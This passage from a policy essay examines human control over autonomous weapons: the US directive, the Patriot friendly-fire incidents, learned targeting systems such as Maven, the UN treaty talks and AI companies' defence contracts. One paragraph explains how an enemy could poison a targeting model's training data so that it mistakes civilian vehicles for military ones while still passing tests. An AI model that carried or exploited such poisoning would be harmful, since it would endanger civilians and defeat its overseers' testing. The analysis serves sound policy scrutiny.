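Officials adopted the language of a human "in the loop", though not consistently. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, quotes a colonel who told reporters during a 2021 discussion of defences against small drones that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". In 2024 the defence department's chief AI officer said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. A White House framework from the same year barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

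### What the US directive requires

The department's general policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve every attack, although the colonel's remark could give the impression that American policy does. The department first issued the directive in the same month that *Losing Humanity* was published, and revised it in January 2023. ARI, an American advocacy group that favours regulating AI, still cited the 2023 version as current policy in its April 2026 paper *Hands on the Trigger*.

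Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. The directive permits both. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

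According to the US Congressional Research Service, this judgment requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who chooses an area, a period and a type of target has exercised judgment in this sense, even if she learns only afterwards what the weapon hit. Because she decides on a class of possible attacks before any of them happens, she is more like someone who writes a rule than someone who decides a case.

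There is a reasonable argument for a flexible word like "appropriate", because a ship's crew can't study each incoming missile, while a commander planning a strike in a city may have hours. But the directive doesn't specify which level is appropriate for which situation, so an outsider would find it hard to show that the department had chosen the wrong one.

### Autonomous weapons with written rules

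Weapons are some of the strongest evidence that written rules are not the same as human control. Boucher, who has said that symbolic AI keeps the human in the loop, calls autonomous weapons "highly advanced expert systems" in his 2020 study. One of his examples is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars without supervision.

The Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a type of radar signal that its makers have stored, then dives at the source. People chose those signals, and an officer chooses where and when to launch, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. If the enemy has put the radar on the roof of a hospital, the drone will still dive at it, because it has no rule about hospitals and nobody checks the target. This is the same kind of mistake as the hiring program's failure to allow for maternity leave, except that it can't be corrected afterwards.

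Such weapons are not rare or new. ARI lists the Phalanx gun that protects ships, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles, all of which can select and attack targets under certain conditions without a person firing each shot. It describes the older systems as running on plain if-then code of a kind that dates from the punch-card era. A 2017 survey of autonomy in weapons by Boulanin and Verbruggen, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covered 381 military systems in use or in development. Machine learning in weapons was still largely experimental then, so most of this autonomy came from ordinary programming.

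Patriot also shows that a rule-based weapon can hit the wrong target even when a person is formally in control. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds to decide.

The Army then tried to restore human control by telling units to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until a person took a deliberate step. In early April another battery's system wrongly identified a US Navy jet as a missile. The tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending this as preparation. But the system was in automatic mode and already had a target, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing the pilot. ARI quotes John Hawley, who studied Patriot for the Army, as concluding that the director either didn't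 know this would happen or "did not remember in the heat of impending action".

Somebody had written that rule, and an engineer could have read it. After the accident, investigators could establish what the system had done and why. ARI regards this as an important advantage of the older software, and it is, because the Army could then correct the procedure. But being able to read the rule didn't help the pilot, because the person who needed to know it didn't have it in mind at that moment. The Army had also put a human in the loop after the first accident, and he gave the order that fired the missile without realising he was making a decision.

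### What learning adds

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has urged states since 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This standard would apply to all autonomous weapons, but it will often be harder to meet with learned systems. An officer can at least know that a Harpy reacts to certain radar signals. If a network has learned to recognise missile launchers from photographs, she may not know whether it responds to the launcher, its tracks in the mud or the trees that crews usually hide under.

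*Hands on the Trigger* makes the same case from a military point of view. ARI argues that training leaves designers with no set of rules they can specify. It adds that a learned system's performance can drop unpredictably, and without warning to operators, when conditions differ from the training data.

ARI's best example is Maven, the defence department's programme for finding objects in drone footage, which began in 2017. The first training images came from US operations in Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, analysts tried to use Maven to track refugee movements, but it was no help until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine. That failure was obvious, but ARI is more worried about a targeting model that gives wrong answers with full confidence when used in a new place.

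The small loan model shows how that can happen. Suppose a clerk misplaces a decimal point and enters an income of 25 times the repayment instead of 2.5. With the original weights:

- sum = 0.8 × 25 − 1 = 19
- score = 1 / (1 + e^(−19)) = 0.99999999

The training data included no applicant like her, yet the model's prediction for her has a higher confidence than its prediction for any applicant it was trained on. The handwritten rule makes the same mistake, because 25 is also more than 3. Written rules can therefore also fail in conditions their authors didn't expect. But anyone can work out beforehand what the rule will do with a 25, while nobody can work out what a large image network will do with every landscape, season and type of camouflage.

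ARI describes the difference less carefully when it writes that neural networks are not deterministic. A frozen network can give the same output for the same input every time, and ARI itself warns elsewhere that an enemy can exploit this consistency. The problem is that engineers can't predict which inputs will produce wrong outputs, even if they can reproduce every output.

Machine learning also gives an enemy new ways to interfere. An enemy who can slip mislabelled pictures into the training data may teach the model to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. The model would then pass any test that relied on the same false labels. A handwritten program has no training data to corrupt, but an enemy can exploit its predictability. If a weapon attacks any source of a certain signal, the enemy can leave a cheap transmitter in an empty field as a decoy. The ICRC wants the people who use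 a weapon to be able to predict what it will do, but those users also want to keep the enemy from predicting it.

An operator depends more on the display when she can't know the rules behind it. In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) treats the interface as an important part of human control. Suppose the screen shows a box around a vehicle, the word "launcher" and a confidence of 94 per cent. The operator can read this easily, but it gives her nothing to compare with what she knows about the place. Showing which parts of the picture affected the answer might help, although the recruiters in the European experiment saw such information and still followed biased advice.

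### Five seconds to decide

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it wouldn't apply to defences that have to react faster. That exemption is necessary because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, and a ship's defensive gun may have missed its only chance to shoot it down by then.

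The figure comes from research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps until about seven. One of the two studies ARI cites asked drivers in a laboratory to understand traffic, not to decide whether to kill someone. ARI also writes that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as with Patriot, the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless, which implies that five seconds would not have saved the Tornado.

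ARI rightly calls the limit a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it. A minimum delay would at least stop designers from building a weapon that leaves no time for oversight. But the minimum could easily become the normal delay. An operator who approved 200 attacks in a day and took five seconds over each would spend less than 17 minutes on all of them.

ARI's other proposal seems more useful for learned systems. The maker would have to document the training data, known types of failure and the conditions the system is suited to before the department bought it. A commander in a new theatre could then find out, for example, that the training data included no pictures of the country she was in.

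### Faster and possibly more accurate

ARI acknowledges that autonomy has military advantages. Software can search far more footage than analysts can, and a force that understands a situation sooner can act before its opponent. A drone that needs a person's approval is useless once the enemy has jammed its radio link. ARI points out that jamming is the strongest military argument for removing the person, but also that nobody could stop a mistake while the link is jammed.

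Autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted soldiers. Russia's delegate saw big advantages in these weapons and no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

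A system with a lower error rate than human analysts can still make more mistakes if its speed leads to more attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of analysts picks 20 targets a day and gets 5 per cent wrong, while a system picks 200 and gets 2 per cent wrong. The analysts make one mistake a day and the system makes four. If the war involved 1,000 attacks either way, the system would make 20 mistakes and the analysts 50. The argument that accurate machines will save civilians therefore depends on the assumption that armies won't use the extra speed to attack more often.

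ARI cites press reports that the US armed forces used Maven together with Anthropic's model Claude in the war with Iran in early 2026, and that AI helped to generate targets faster than people alone could have. People still decided what to attack. ARI adds that the operations produced targeting errors, and that it isn't clear whether analysts had the capacity to check the recommendations properly. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI caused the errors.

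### Whether to stop talking about the loop

DiNapoli would like the defence department to drop the phrase "human in the loop". He has four objections. It is often unclear where the loop begins and ends. The phrase sets no standard for how much the person has to contribute. It draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system, and encourages policymakers to add a person at the end. It was also made for simple, separate decisions, whereas people and machines now share complex processes.

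He illustrates the first objection with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving, because she steers and decides when to switch the system on, but she is only on the loop for keeping a distance from the next car. Military examples are harder to classify. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a fighter and take orders from its pilot, much as players take plays from a coach. If one drone leaves its task to deal with a missile heading for the pilot's aircraft, the pilot may be in the loop for the mission but out of it for that shot. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, has said that a person who only gives the initial order is out of the loop.

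"A human is in the loop" is ambiguous, but a policy can fix this fairly simply by naming the decision, as in "a person approves each target." The objection that "in the loop" sets no standard is more serious, as the Patriot director's order shows.

DiNapoli would replace the requirement for a human in the loop with meaningful human control over how the department develops, selects and attacks targets, and he thinks its existing practice already amounts to this in a disjointed form. An advantage of this standard is that it counts the work of designers and testers. But "meaningful" needs a definition just as badly, which is why he proposes a test for it and why philosophers have tried to state its conditions. Counting everyone's contribution is also risky, because an army could point to years of careful design and testing even if nobody had looked at the building before the weapon hit it. Whether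 a person approved a particular attack may be a crude question, but an investigator can answer it with yes or no.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts met for 30 days to work out the elements of a possible agreement.

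The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, in its draft of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system can still fit this description if a person has set the parameters of the target, so the draft distinguishes writing the criteria from selecting the target. Without that provision, a government could argue that a rule-based weapon such as the Harpy isn't autonomous because people chose the radar signals it attacks.

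It doesn't ban such weapons, though it prohibits using them if people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure this mainly through decisions made in advance, such as limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. People should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable itself. An army could satisfy all of this without a person approving each attack.

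Under one measure, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify the parameters of its mission without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". For example, if commanders limit a drone to attacking tanks in one valley, it shouldn't be able to learn during the flight to attack trucks in the next valley as well. The word "including" means the measure also covers a handwritten program that widens its own mission.

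The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after further changes. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report didn't fully reflect states' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", suggests that even the agreed definition may conceal differences.

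The ICRC had also supported the draft as a starting point. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, defended a requirement that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and proposed two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because such weapons could hardly be relied on to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The second, which earlier drafts had contained, would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

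The ICRC's example for the second proposal is a civilian bus that may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but not once it goes back to carrying civilians. Target criteria that correctly include the bus in the morning could therefore lead to civilian deaths in the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military object all day. The proposal would thus limit autonomous weapons to targets for which a decision made in advance is least likely to become outdated, whatever technique the software uses.

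The treaty's members met for their review conference in Geneva in November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, but that the United States, Russia and others prevented it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

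The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to begin negotiating binding rules at once. On 24 November its president (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*) told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Almost every government at the talks, including Russia's, would agree with that statement, which suggests that it settles little.

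### The defence department and the AI companies

While diplomats discussed what states may do with autonomous weapons, the American company Anthropic tried to limit the use of its AI models by contract. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed". His department wanted to be free to use AI companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The government moved to cut the company off from defence work, and in March Anthropic sued.

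The department had a point, since it would be odd for company executives, whom voters can't remove, to decide how a country defends itself. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit when no American statute requires a person to approve an attack. ARI wants Congress to fill that gap. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. Under the terms it published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It is uncertain how much that clause rules out, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, not human control of each attack.

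Neither company's condition would have much effect on the use of AI to suggest targets. In Maven, the software finds possible targets and people decide what to do about them, so the weapon isn't autonomous. An analyst who gets hundreds of suggestions a day is in much the same position as the programmers who approved nearly all of their agent's requests.

### How the texts treat learned systems

None of these texts bans learned systems as such or exempts a weapon because people wrote its rules. The table compares the texts' provisions.

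| Text or proposal | What it asks of people | What it adds about learning |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | New tests if learning changes how the system operates |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Context-appropriate judgement and control | No significant change to the mission without a person, including through learning in use |
| ICRC's proposals | Anticipating and limiting the effects; no autonomous attacks on people | No separate rule, but a demand that the system be explainable |
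| ARI's proposals | At least five seconds to decide, with exceptions | Makers must document training data and known failures |

The entry on new tests comes from the Congressional Research Service's account of the directive. Like the UN draft, that provision targets systems that change after people have approved them. The French Constitutional Council made nearly the same distinction. A network that its makers have frozen raises no difficulty under the directive's provision or the UN draft's, however unreadable its weights are. It would have more difficulty meeting the demand for explainability, if states keep that demand in a future agreement and take it seriously.

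Both provisions also leave open how much change is too much. With the small loan model, a manager could see how far an update had moved the threshold and judge whether that was acceptable. An update to a targeting model might change which vehicles it mistakes for launchers while leaving its average accuracy at 95 per cent. A test that reports only the average would not detect this change, even if the model had begun to mistake school buses for launchers.
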